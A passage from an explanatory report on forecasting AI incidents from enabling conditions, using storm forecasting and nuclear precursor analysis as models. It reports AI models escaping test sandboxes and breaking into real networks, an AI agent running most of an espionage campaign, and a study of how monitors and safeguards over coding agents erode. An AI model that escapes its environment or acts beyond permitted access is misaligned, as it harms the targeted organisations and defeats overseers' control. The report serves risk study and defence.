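The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the humans', differing by up to 6% on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. If the humans' estimates are more accurate, the other eight models probably underestimate the effect of AI.

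Other simplifications can make the risk estimates too high or too low. The models assume that every attacker can make full use of the AI's dangerous skills, so the risk would be lower than estimated if safeguards work. They also leave out any new protection for defenders, who can use AI too. And they may underestimate rare but enormous losses, which experts find hard to include when estimating an average.

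Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the models useful for comparisons, such as where defenders should focus first, but even these need care because the direction of the change may come from the method in at least two scenarios. The models are most useful for locating disagreements. Two people who argue about whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" can find that they agree about the chance that an attack succeeds and differ only about how many new groups will attempt one.

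### Epidemic risk if AI matches virologists

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked directly for the final probability, without going through the intermediate steps. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

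The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the institute asked the experts to assume that an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This meets the condition, so the survey now implies a risk of 1.5%, or closer to 0.4% if both safeguards are in place.

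This is the clearest example of a conditional forecast in AI risk. The experts named a testable capability and said in advance how much their estimate would change if a model passed the test. The estimate could then rise fivefold when a model passed, even if no more people had died.

Experts who expected the condition to be met after 2030 were probably also imagining a world with better laboratory robots, more capable agents and more people who knew how to use them, so some of the rise to 1.5% may reflect those changes. The test result arrived at least five years earlier than most had expected, when those changes may not have happened yet. The experts might have given a lower figure if the institute had asked about a model that passed the test in 2025 with everything else unchanged.

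More years of data won't soon show which estimate is right, either. If the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.3%, the probability of ten years without one is 0.997^10, or 97%. If the annual chance is 1.5%, the probability is still 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13, which is almost no evidence.

### When conditions occur together

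An estimate can go wrong even if every individual probability in it is right. Suppose each of the four conditions for a serious incident (capability, access, autonomy and weak oversight) has a 0.3 chance of being present at a given company. If they are independent, the chance of all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081

or less than 1%. If they always occur together, it is 0.3. The second figure is 37 times the first, and the only difference between them is how the conditions are related.

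To find the right figure, a forecaster has to estimate each condition given the ones already present. If high capability makes wide access more likely, and both make autonomy and weak oversight more likely, the calculation might be

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.10

That is 12 times the independent estimate, although each condition on its own can still have a probability of 0.3.

Competition between AI companies is one reason to expect the conditions to change together. A company afraid of falling behind has reasons to train a more capable model, connect it to more of its customers' systems, and let it work longer without asking for approval. It also has less time to test the model and build monitors. Each decision might look tolerable to the team that makes it, even though the same pressure affects all the other decisions too.

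A small model shows the effect. Suppose competition is intense half of the time, and each condition then has a probability of 0.5. In calmer periods the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.3 for each condition. If the conditions are independent within each kind of period, the chance of all four is

0.5 × 0.5^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 = 0.03125 + 0.00005 = 0.0313

This is almost four times the 0.0081 that multiplying the averages would give. Nearly all of the risk falls in the competitive periods, when the chance that all four conditions hold is 6.25%, compared with 0.01% in calm ones. A forecaster who can't observe the conditions directly might therefore learn a lot from watching how hard the companies are competing.

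One condition can also make another less likely. Capability thresholds are meant to do this by requiring better oversight when a model becomes more capable. If such a rule cut the chance of weak oversight to 0.1 whenever the other three conditions were present, and those three were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0027, a third of the estimate that assumes all four are independent. This is perhaps the best argument for thresholds, and a company can benefit from them without calculating any risk.

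There is some evidence that AI companies don't always respond to competition by cutting safety work. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. But a forecaster needs to know whether the companies would also slow down when the enabling conditions were present and no incident had yet occurred.

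SaferAI's models address part of this problem. Several factors depend on the same benchmark score, so a more capable AI can raise all of them at once. But the models leave out competition and treat access to the AI as certain. METR reached its verdict without multiplying separate estimates, because its staff looked at means, motive and opportunity in the same companies during the same month. Observing the overlap directly is better than multiplying separate estimates, when someone has the access to do it.

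### Who publishes scored forecasts

No organisation appears to issue regular forecasts of AI incidents from enabling conditions and then score them. Anthropic comes close to a regular schedule, with risk reports in February and August 2026 and outside reviews of both. But a conclusion such as "low" cannot be scored, because an incident could follow without proving it wrong. Cotra considers AI companies' claims in general too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove.

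Murray and colleagues ask readers not to treat their results as a forecast of real risk in the coming years. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates are forecasts, but of an event so rare that a decade may pass without a case to score them against.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus score predictions, including some about AI. Their users mostly answer separate questions, each with its own deadline, and can use any method. A good record would show that people can predict events in AI, but not whether considering capability, access, autonomy and weak oversight helped them. To test that, forecasters would have to record the state of these conditions with every forecast, including forecasts for the many periods without an incident.

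## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Without forecasts recorded at the time, the next best test is to check whether information available before well-known events would have justified a watch. Three cases suit this test: an espionage campaign carried out largely by an AI agent, break-ins by AI models during security tests, and two flaws in the web programming language PHP that many people expected attackers to use on a huge scale.

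### Rules for a retrospective watch

It is easy to find warning signs once you know what happened, so the rules have to come first:

1. Choose a date before the event.
2. Use only what people had published by then.
3. Record each condition as present, absent or unknown.
4. Issue a three-month watch if every condition is present, an outlook if some are unknown and none is absent, and nothing if any is absent.

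All three cases involve breaking into computers, so the list of enabling conditions includes a motive and an exposed target as well as capability, access, autonomy and weak oversight. The forecasts cover incidents of any severity because it is debatable whether any of the three was serious.

This is an illustration of the method, not a validation study. Anyone who applies the rules now already knows how each case ended, and that affects which old documents seem relevant. A validation study would use raters who don't know the outcomes. It would give them randomly chosen dates, most of them uneventful, and only the documents published by each date.

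| Condition | Espionage, 1 September 2025 | Test break-ins, 20 July 2026 | PHP flaws, 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Present | Present | Present |
| Access | Present | Absent | Present |
| Autonomy | Present | Present | Present |
| Weak oversight | Present | Unknown | Present |
| Motive | Present | Present | Present |
| Exposed target | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Forecast | Watch | Nothing | Outlook |

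### Espionage with a programming agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions, such as whether to go ahead with an attack.

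Two weeks earlier, an outsider could already have recorded all six conditions as present. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the company published threat reports in March and August 2025. The August report described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That case is evidence of capability and autonomy, and also of weak oversight, because Anthropic stopped the criminal only after there were victims. Anyone could buy access to the agent, and state hackers have had motives and poorly defended targets for decades.

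In September, the attackers left a surprising amount of the work to Claude. A rating of "present" doesn't show this, because an agent that helps a criminal gets the same rating as one that runs most of an operation.

The watch would have been correct but hard to lift, because the conditions persisted after September. Anthropic's 2026 report covers further misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in cyber operations and six other areas. An incident is almost certain to follow a watch that stays in force for more than a year, but such a watch gives people very little information about when to be careful.

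### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar incidents involving Meta and Google models.

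The first rule is hard to follow here because Anthropic found its cases by reviewing transcripts of earlier test runs. The chosen date is the day before OpenAI's disclosure, so the exercise tests only whether an outsider could have expected the news. Even a correct watch would have come too late for some of the victims.

Most of the conditions were in place by 20 July. A model had beaten the UK government's small simulated network in April. Test agents work without asking for approval, and their instructions to attack supply the motive. Anthropic says in its September assessment that switching off a model's cyber safeguards is standard in such tests. The table still lists oversight as "unknown" because outsiders could not tell how closely anyone watched the runs as they happened.

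Internet access was the unexpected condition. A misconfiguration had connected Anthropic's models to the open internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without it. An outsider had little reason to doubt that the models were offline, so a forecaster following the rules would have recorded access as absent, issued no forecast, and missed the event.

The mistake was to treat the test's design as a measurement. Nobody outside had checked the connection, so a rating of "unknown" would have been better and would have produced an outlook. Before the first Tinker tornado, the air changed after the measurement, whereas in Anthropic's tests the connection had been there all along without the people in charge knowing.

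In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the test environment was isolated, but the models were capable enough to get out by themselves. A strong enough model can therefore gain access it was not given.

A third route to internet access was a deliberate decision by testers to grant it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers gave it access. The testers could have recorded this condition correctly before they started, but an outsider could not have.

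The number of disclosures between July and September partly reflects which developers were looking for incidents, since Anthropic's July post encouraged others to review their transcripts. METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's cases independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) explains that researchers at the security company Calif had used AI to help develop working attacks earlier in the year. They told the PHP Foundation about the flaws, and it spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts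 before the public release.

The date for this case is 16 October, the day before the first known attempts to use the flaws. By then the public had good evidence that AI could help with this kind of work. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026), published on 1 May, described how Calif found the flaw by pairing AI models with human experts. That attack was less dangerous because it worked only for someone who could already run code on the server. Capable models were also available to download, which met the conditions of access, autonomy and weak oversight.

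Before the announcement of 21 October, an outsider did not know whether PHP had a flaw that would let a stranger in, so the exposed target is "unknown" and the rules give an outlook. The announcement supplied that information, and from that day the rules give a watch.

Attempts came quickly. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first to 17 October and the start of mass activity to shortly after the fixes came out. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.)

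The first well-documented success came two days later. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, reports that attackers ran 35 commands on decoy servers belonging to the security researcher Adel Karimi. Karimi warned that the servers' setup made the attack easier than usual. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the security company GreyNoise had still seen only about six successful attacks as of 29 October.

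A separate operation was more serious. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an attack observed on 25 October by the security company Dream, which suspects a group linked to China. The attacker narrowed down the targets in stages:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Firewalls with a management page open to the internet | About 19,000 |
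| Firewalls that reported their software version | About 5,000 |
| Firewalls in four chosen countries with a suitable version | 240 |
| Servers taken over | 25 |

The attack therefore worked on about one in ten of the final targets, and three of the 25 servers were in a network affiliated with the US government. The final number is small partly because of which countries the attacker chose, so it doesn't show how many of the 19,000 were vulnerable.

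The evidence of AI's part in this attack is circumstantial. Dream found Claude Code installed on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. This evidence doesn't show how much the attacker needed AI's help.

Jones (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways* that attackers began using one of the flaws against Israeli organisations on 30 October. They got in through unpatched security gateways and ran malware that erases data. A second wave began on 2 November and hit organisations in several sectors around the world, but did not use the same malware.

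Most attackers in this case unexpectedly lacked one of the enabling conditions, capability. Calif's team and the group behind the firewall break-ins could turn the flaws into working attacks, but most of the millions of early attempts failed. A forecaster who rates capability by what the best team can do will overestimate the harm from everyone else.

### When a precaution works

The PHP watch was a hit within ten days of the fixes if it was for "a destructive attack through these flaws", but it looks like a false alarm if it was for mass break-ins at ordinary websites. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reports that no site running WordPress, the popular publishing software, had been broken into by 30 October, although more than 22.6 million systems were potentially affected.

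People also dispute whether the firewall and gateway attacks were AI incidents. They were if it is enough that AI helped researchers find the flaw, but the evidence is much thinner if AI has to take part in the attack itself. A forecaster has to settle both questions before the watch begins, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the definition that makes the watch look right.

As a precaution, Japanese banks took services offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The question is fair, but the absence of a mass break-in doesn't show whether the reaction was excessive.

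Suppose conditions like those of 21 October are followed by mass break-ins 40% of the time if nobody reacts, and 5% of the time if administrators install fixes and disconnect vulnerable systems. A forecaster who issued 100 such watches would have 60 false alarms if people ignored them and 95 if people acted. The forecasts would be equally good in both cases, but the 35 mass break-ins that the precautions prevented would count as false alarms.

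A forecaster who credits precaution for every quiet outcome can never be proved wrong. To test whether a precaution worked, it is better to look at the systems that did not get it. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that millions of websites and servers still lacked the fixes. If the fixes had been the main thing stopping attackers, large numbers of those systems should have been compromised, and apparently they were not.

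This suggests that break-ins were limited in large part because the attack was difficult. Whittaker credits luck as well as the coordinated release, and the BSI found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. But early fixes at the largest hosts may also have protected systems that lacked the fixes, by making a reliable attack less worth developing. Figures for break-ins at similar servers with and without the fixes would make the comparison much more convincing.

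### The quiet periods

All three cases were included in the exercise because an incident happened, so they can produce hits and misses but not false alarms, and they can't be used to calculate a false alarm ratio. If the PHP outlook counts as a hit, the rules caught two of the three cases, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%, which is too wide for the hit rate to be of much use.

False alarms can only show up in periods when the conditions were present and nothing happened. The PHP case contains at least two.

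One incident began in 2024, when researchers found the bugs behind PHP2Shell. According to Whittaker, nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the problem. An exposed target therefore existed for two years with no known attack, and a forecaster who relied on that condition alone would have raised a false alarm for all that time. The danger came when somebody became able to exploit the bugs with AI's help.

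The other period began on 1 May 2026, when Calif published its account of the 21-year-old flaw. Suppose a less strict forecaster had responded by issuing a one-month watch for attacks through an old PHP flaw that researchers had found with AI, and had renewed it every month. The five watches from May to September would have been false alarms and the October watch a hit, for a false alarm ratio of 83%, worse than Finley's 72% in 1884. Three-month watches from the same date would have produced one false alarm and one hit, for a ratio of 50%. The forecaster would have known the same things in both cases, so a false alarm ratio means little without the length of the watch.

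"Nothing happened" also only means that nobody reported anything. Whittaker notes that Amazon found some use of the flaws before the public release, possibly by skilled attackers who had discovered or stolen the details. If there was an attack in August that nobody noticed, one of the monthly warnings counted as a false alarm was correct.

The tests at Anthropic come closer to providing a proper count of quiet cases. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company first searched 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search missed the fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins.

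If all four break-ins belong to the group of 141,000, the rate is about 1 in 35,000 runs. A watch for any single run would almost always be a false alarm. For the whole set of tests, the expected number of break-ins is four, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − e^(−4) = 98%

The same conditions can justify near certainty that a testing programme will have an incident, even though the chance of one in tomorrow's test is tiny. The rate of 1 in 35,000 is probably too low for runs that were actually connected, because the 141,000 runs include every one in which a connection was possible. The rate also depends on how well the search works, and the first search found only three of the four known cases.

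### Forecasts that have resolved

A few public forecasts about these conditions have since resolved, mostly because AI improved faster than expected. AI matched top virologists on a laboratory test by April 2025, years before most of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected. Those experts must have put the chance of this happening by then below 50%, so on a yes-or-no question their Brier scores would have been worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

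The AI Security Institute also underestimated how fast cyber capability was growing. In May 2026, METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust. Neither organization gave probabilities, so these forecasts have no Brier scores.

Unlike the forecasts of capabilities, the forecast of harm in the PHP case was too high. Whittaker admits to having expected an initial wave of mass hacks, which didn't come. In mid-2026, the yearly incident count was on pace to fall just below the range the hackathon team had projected, though that projection was of reports rather than harm, and the year isn't over. These examples are too few to establish that experts underestimate capabilities and overestimate harm, but they are a good reason to score the two kinds of forecast separately.

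A single forecast of harm can hide errors about both the enabling conditions and whether harm follows from them. A 2025 forecast of mass break-ins, for example, would have depended on whether AI would help someone write a working attack on most of the web within a year or so, and on whether break-ins would follow.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a working attack | 10% | 95% |
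| Chance of mass break-ins if there is one | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of mass break-ins | 5% | 4.75% |

If no mass break-ins follow, A and B will have almost identical Brier scores for harm, about 0.0025 and 0.0023. For the working attack, which Calif did write, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.0025. Someone who had asked them only about harm would have no reason to trust B more the next time.

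## Whether the reasons for success in meteorology hold for AI

The argument for forecasting AI incidents in the way meteorologists forecast storms is an argument by analogy. Forecasting from conditions works for storms because five things are true of them, and it should work for AI incidents as far as the same things are true there:

1. People understand the causes.
2. Forecasters can observe the conditions.
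3. The events are frequent enough to score the forecasts.
4. The link between conditions and events is stable.
5. The thing being forecast does not react to the forecast.

A strong premise can partly make up for a weak one. For example, NSF NCAR's experimental system needs less theory because it can learn from thousands of storm reports a year. A forecaster with few past events to learn from needs a good theory.

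### Understood causes

Tornado forecasters have succeeded with an incomplete theory. Physics explains why a thunderstorm needs moisture, instability and lift, but not yet how rotation forms close to the ground.

The theory of AI incidents is much less developed than that of weather. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about the most capable general-purpose systems and attributes it to the pace of technological change. No established theory identifies capability, access, autonomy and weak oversight as the enabling conditions, or specifies how much weight each should get.

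Some enabling conditions for AI incidents are close to logical requirements. An agent that can't reach a network can't break into it, whatever happens inside the model. Forecasters can use these requirements to rule incidents out, just as they can rule out a thunderstorm in completely dry air. But they can't use them to estimate the chance of an incident when every condition is present.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

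Systems safety is a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have learned that an accident can come from the way parts interact, even if each part works as designed. In such cases, someone who only checks whether each condition on a list is present can miss the danger.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) applied this thinking to AI coding agents inside a typical AI company. Its definition of loss of control is broader than Apollo Research's and covers any state in which staff can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm.

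The researchers first traced how commands and feedback flow between the safety team, the engineers and the agent. The safety team can shut an agent down, but the order may come too late if approval takes time or the warning is waiting in a queue. The researchers question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how fast agents act. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time. This company looks fine on a checklist because it has a working monitor and staff with the authority to intervene.

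They then looked for ways in which ordinary work could wear safeguards down, and describe four:

- Safeguards weaken together. Staff grant exceptions, delete alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules while agents submit more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all push in the same direction.
- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitors are still tuned to the old one.
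- Agents write a growing share of the code and tests that staff use to judge the agents' later work, so an agent's systematic errors become part of the standard.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking that the code matches the explanation.

A hypothetical example shows how much erosion can matter. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful changes. Then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful changes get past all three. If each safeguard weakens over a year until it misses 30%, the share that gets past all three rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, which is 27 times as high. A checklist that records only whether each safeguard exists would show no change.

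Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that these hazards occur in practice. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they accept that other analysts would have produced a different list. Their method for studying erosion assumes that everyone, including the agent, is trying to do the job properly, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. They argue convincingly that such accidents could happen at a company with all the usual safeguards, but they provide no evidence of how often these accidents happen.

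A forecaster can answer much of the objection by measuring conditions instead of just checking whether they are present. Before the Iowa flood, for example, balloon measurements showed how much the cap had weakened in a day. Carlucci and colleagues propose similar measurements for AI companies, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, how much code agents write relative to how much reviewers can check, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. If reviewers have half as long for each change as they did six months ago, a forecaster can raise the estimated probability of an incident even though every safeguard still exists.

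A tornado touches down at a definite moment, but staff could lose control of a codebase over many months, with no trigger or date. Better measurement doesn't remove this difference, so a forecast that anyone can score has to specify a definite event, such as a harmful change by an agent that staff fail to reverse within 24 hours.

### Observable conditions

Weather measurements miss some small features, but they're public, and the air does not conceal anything on purpose.

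Outsiders can look up an AI model's time horizon, but not what its users permit it to do or how often its monitors work. The rules are also only partly public. Carlucci and colleagues compared published safety frameworks, other company documents and laws, and found about 50 points where the public account of a company's controls was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the public account doesn't name who maintains the rules on access, who assesses catastrophic risk, or who can pause or restrict a system. It names someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may well have such people without disclosing it.

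Much of the missing information is probably in the companies' records, so the obstacle is mostly secrecy. METR's visits show that companies can let outsiders examine them. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing only summary figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because details such as gaps in monitoring would help attackers.

But disclosure wouldn't reveal a condition the company doesn't know about, like the internet connection in Anthropic's security tests. It also wouldn't reveal a model's motives, which nobody can yet measure well.

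### How many forecasts it takes to find an error

The Storm Prediction Center issues around 1,000 watches a year, so its forecasters soon learn whether their probabilities are right. Forecasters of AI incidents would need a large sample too.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of an incident again and again, and a critic suspects that the true rate is 10%. The critic agrees to reject the 5% only if a true rate of 5% would produce that many incidents less than one time in twenty. The exact figures, assuming independent cases, are:

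| Forecasts | Incidents expected at 5% | Incidents expected at 10% | Incidents needed to reject 5% | Chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 55% |
| 150 | 7.5 | 15 | 13 | 75% |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 86% |

With 20 forecasts, the critic will usually fail to catch a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of two. For other probabilities, a standard approximation gives the number of forecasts needed for about an 80% chance of catching the error:

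n ≈ (1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

Here p is the stated probability and q is the true rate. For 5% and 10%, n is about 150. (The table shows that this is slightly optimistic.)

A forecaster who makes one forecast per quarter for a whole country would need more than 37 years to make 150. Forecasting 150 hospitals separately would take one quarter, provided their incidents are independent. If the hospitals share software and clustering doubles the variance of the total, the critic needs about twice as many forecasts.

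Distinguishing between probabilities is much harder for rare events. By the formula, telling a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance takes about 8,000 forecasts, or 8,000 years for a catastrophe that is forecast annually. In general, the critic needs enough forecasts to expect about eight events at the lower rate, but even one unprecedented catastrophe would be unacceptable.

### Measuring how close a partial failure came

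Regulators of nuclear power have the same problem, because severe reactor accidents are so rare. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has analysed partial failures to learn how close each came to core damage, in which reactor fuel overheats. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page explains the method. When something goes wrong at a plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts take that failure as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed:

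conditional core damage probability = P(core damage | what actually went wrong)

If equipment was broken but no emergency occurred, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The fault counts as a precursor if the increase was at least 1 in a million. For emergencies, the threshold can be higher, depending on the plant. A precursor is called "important" if the calculated probability is at least 1 in 10,000, and "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

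The NRC starts from reports that plants have to submit by law. There were 165 such reports in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Analysts quickly set aside 141 of them, examined the other 24, and found nine precursors. An inspection added a tenth.

*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) analyses the shutdown of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020, during a derecho, a long-lived windstorm that comes with a line of thunderstorms. At 11:38 a.m., after a severe weather watch for the area, operators suspended fuel movements and began hourly checks of the two emergency diesel generators. At 12:35 p.m. a grid disturbance started both generators, and at 12:49 the plant lost outside power and the reactor shut down automatically. The wind, which probably peaked near 130 mph, had damaged all six of the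 plant's outside power sources.

The generators kept the safety systems running. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's water supply, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power did not return to the safety systems for about 25 hours.

The reactor core was not damaged, but the analysis put the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000. About 35% of that risk came from the most likely path to damage, in which both generators failed, two systems for pumping water into the reactor also failed, and operators could not restore power within 30 minutes. The risk was especially high because the plant had only two safety generators and no neighbouring reactor to draw power from.

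The figure depends heavily on the analysts' assumptions. It would have been about ten times higher if they had not counted on FLEX, a set of portable pumps and generators for emergencies. Nobody had much experience of how reliable this equipment was. A laboratory review suggested that the portable generators were 3 to 10 times as likely to fail to start as permanent ones, and Hunter's best estimate assumed that the equipment was three times as likely to fail. Hunter also dropped the model's requirement that power return within 72 hours, and calls both choices key uncertainties.

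The slides from NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* give a preliminary estimate of 1 in 1,000, which would have made the event a "significant" precursor, the kind reported to Congress. The final figure is just below the threshold for that category. The revision may have been justified, but the difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

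*Fukushima 10 years later*, by Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, says that the NRC at first declined to look more closely at the risk at Duane Arnold and reversed that decision only after a staff member dissented. If that is right, the list of precursors depends partly on which events someone insists on analysing.

The fact that the core stayed intact doesn't test the calculation either. That outcome was 99.92% likely if the chance of core damage was 8 in 10,000, and still 99.2% likely if the chance was ten times higher.

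Even so, precursor analysis is a large improvement on counting. Hunter's annual report lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and the two most serious account for about 65% of the total risk, so each carried, on average, as much risk as 67 of the others. A count would have given all 74 the same weight. Hunter found no rising trend in the precursors and takes this as a sign that oversight works, but with so few events a moderate rise could easily go unnoticed. Failures of emergency diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors in the latest three years, tying the highest three-year total since the programme began.

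The method is promising for AI because analysts can test individual safeguards far more often than they can observe an accident. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail in turn, each with a 10% chance, so that the overall chance is 0.1%. To check whether the overall chance is really 0.2%, the critic needs about 8,000 trials. To check whether one safeguard fails 20% of the time instead of 10%, the critic needs only about 70. Testing all three takes about 210 trials instead of 8,000. (The later safeguards have to be tested in the state that the earlier failures leave them in, because failures often go together.)

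An analyst studying one of the 2026 security tests in which a model broke into a real company's network would take the break-in as given, then estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail and allow serious harm. That requires failure rates for monitors, access controls and security teams. The nuclear industry has collected failure rates for its equipment for decades, but AI companies have barely started collecting them.

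Carlucci and colleagues doubt that the approach can work for loss of control. They point out that there is no established way to divide it into steps, that no such catastrophe has happened yet, and that tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. One of the four, Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, also worked on that organisation's cyber models, so the objection doesn't come from a general opposition to quantitative modelling. It is a strong argument against trusting an overall probability, but a weaker one against testing the safeguards one by one, because a monitor's failure rate is useful to know even if nobody can list every path to disaster.

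### A stable link

The physics that turns unstable air into storms is the same today as in 1948, so meteorologists can learn from decades of cases. The record of storms has changed since then, and some indices work better in one region than in another, but neither problem comes from a change in how storms form.

With AI, the link between enabling conditions and incidents can change within weeks. A software update can make an agent more or less dangerous even if its permissions, users and supervisors stay the same. Changes in the people around the system also matter, and there is good data on this from attacks on software flaws.

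*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ratio of newly exploited security flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026. The data come from VulnCheck, the security company that published the analysis. A forecaster who applied the old ratio to the flaws published in the first half of 2026 would have predicted about 950 newly exploited flaws, but there were 495.

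The ratio fell because published flaws multiplied while attacks grew slowly. Compared with the previous six months, the number of published flaws rose by 45% and the number of newly exploited flaws by 10%. AI is now finding many flaws, but Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 that people credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. A summary on Empirical Security's *Research* page makes a similar point about 2026 as a whole: disclosures more than tripled, and exploited flaws did not keep pace. (Many attacks come months after a flaw is published, so the latest ratios may still rise.)

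A link that has looked stable can also change. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) reported that the time attackers took to exploit flaws had followed a "highly consistent" pattern in 2024 and 2025. Garrity's next report put the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

One reply is to choose conditions closer to the cause. The publication of a security flaw is a poor condition because most flaws are of little use to attackers. Public, working attack code combined with thousands of exposed systems that lack the fix should have a steadier link to attacks, just as moisture and instability are a better guide to storms than a familiar pattern on the weather map.

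The other reply is to re-estimate the link often, but this works only when events are frequent. If a vendor changes its model every quarter, a forecaster who needs 150 cases to detect an error has to collect them all within that quarter.

### Opponents who can read the forecast

Unlike a tornado, a criminal can read a forecast and react to it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a published software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, publishes new scores every day, and anyone can download them.

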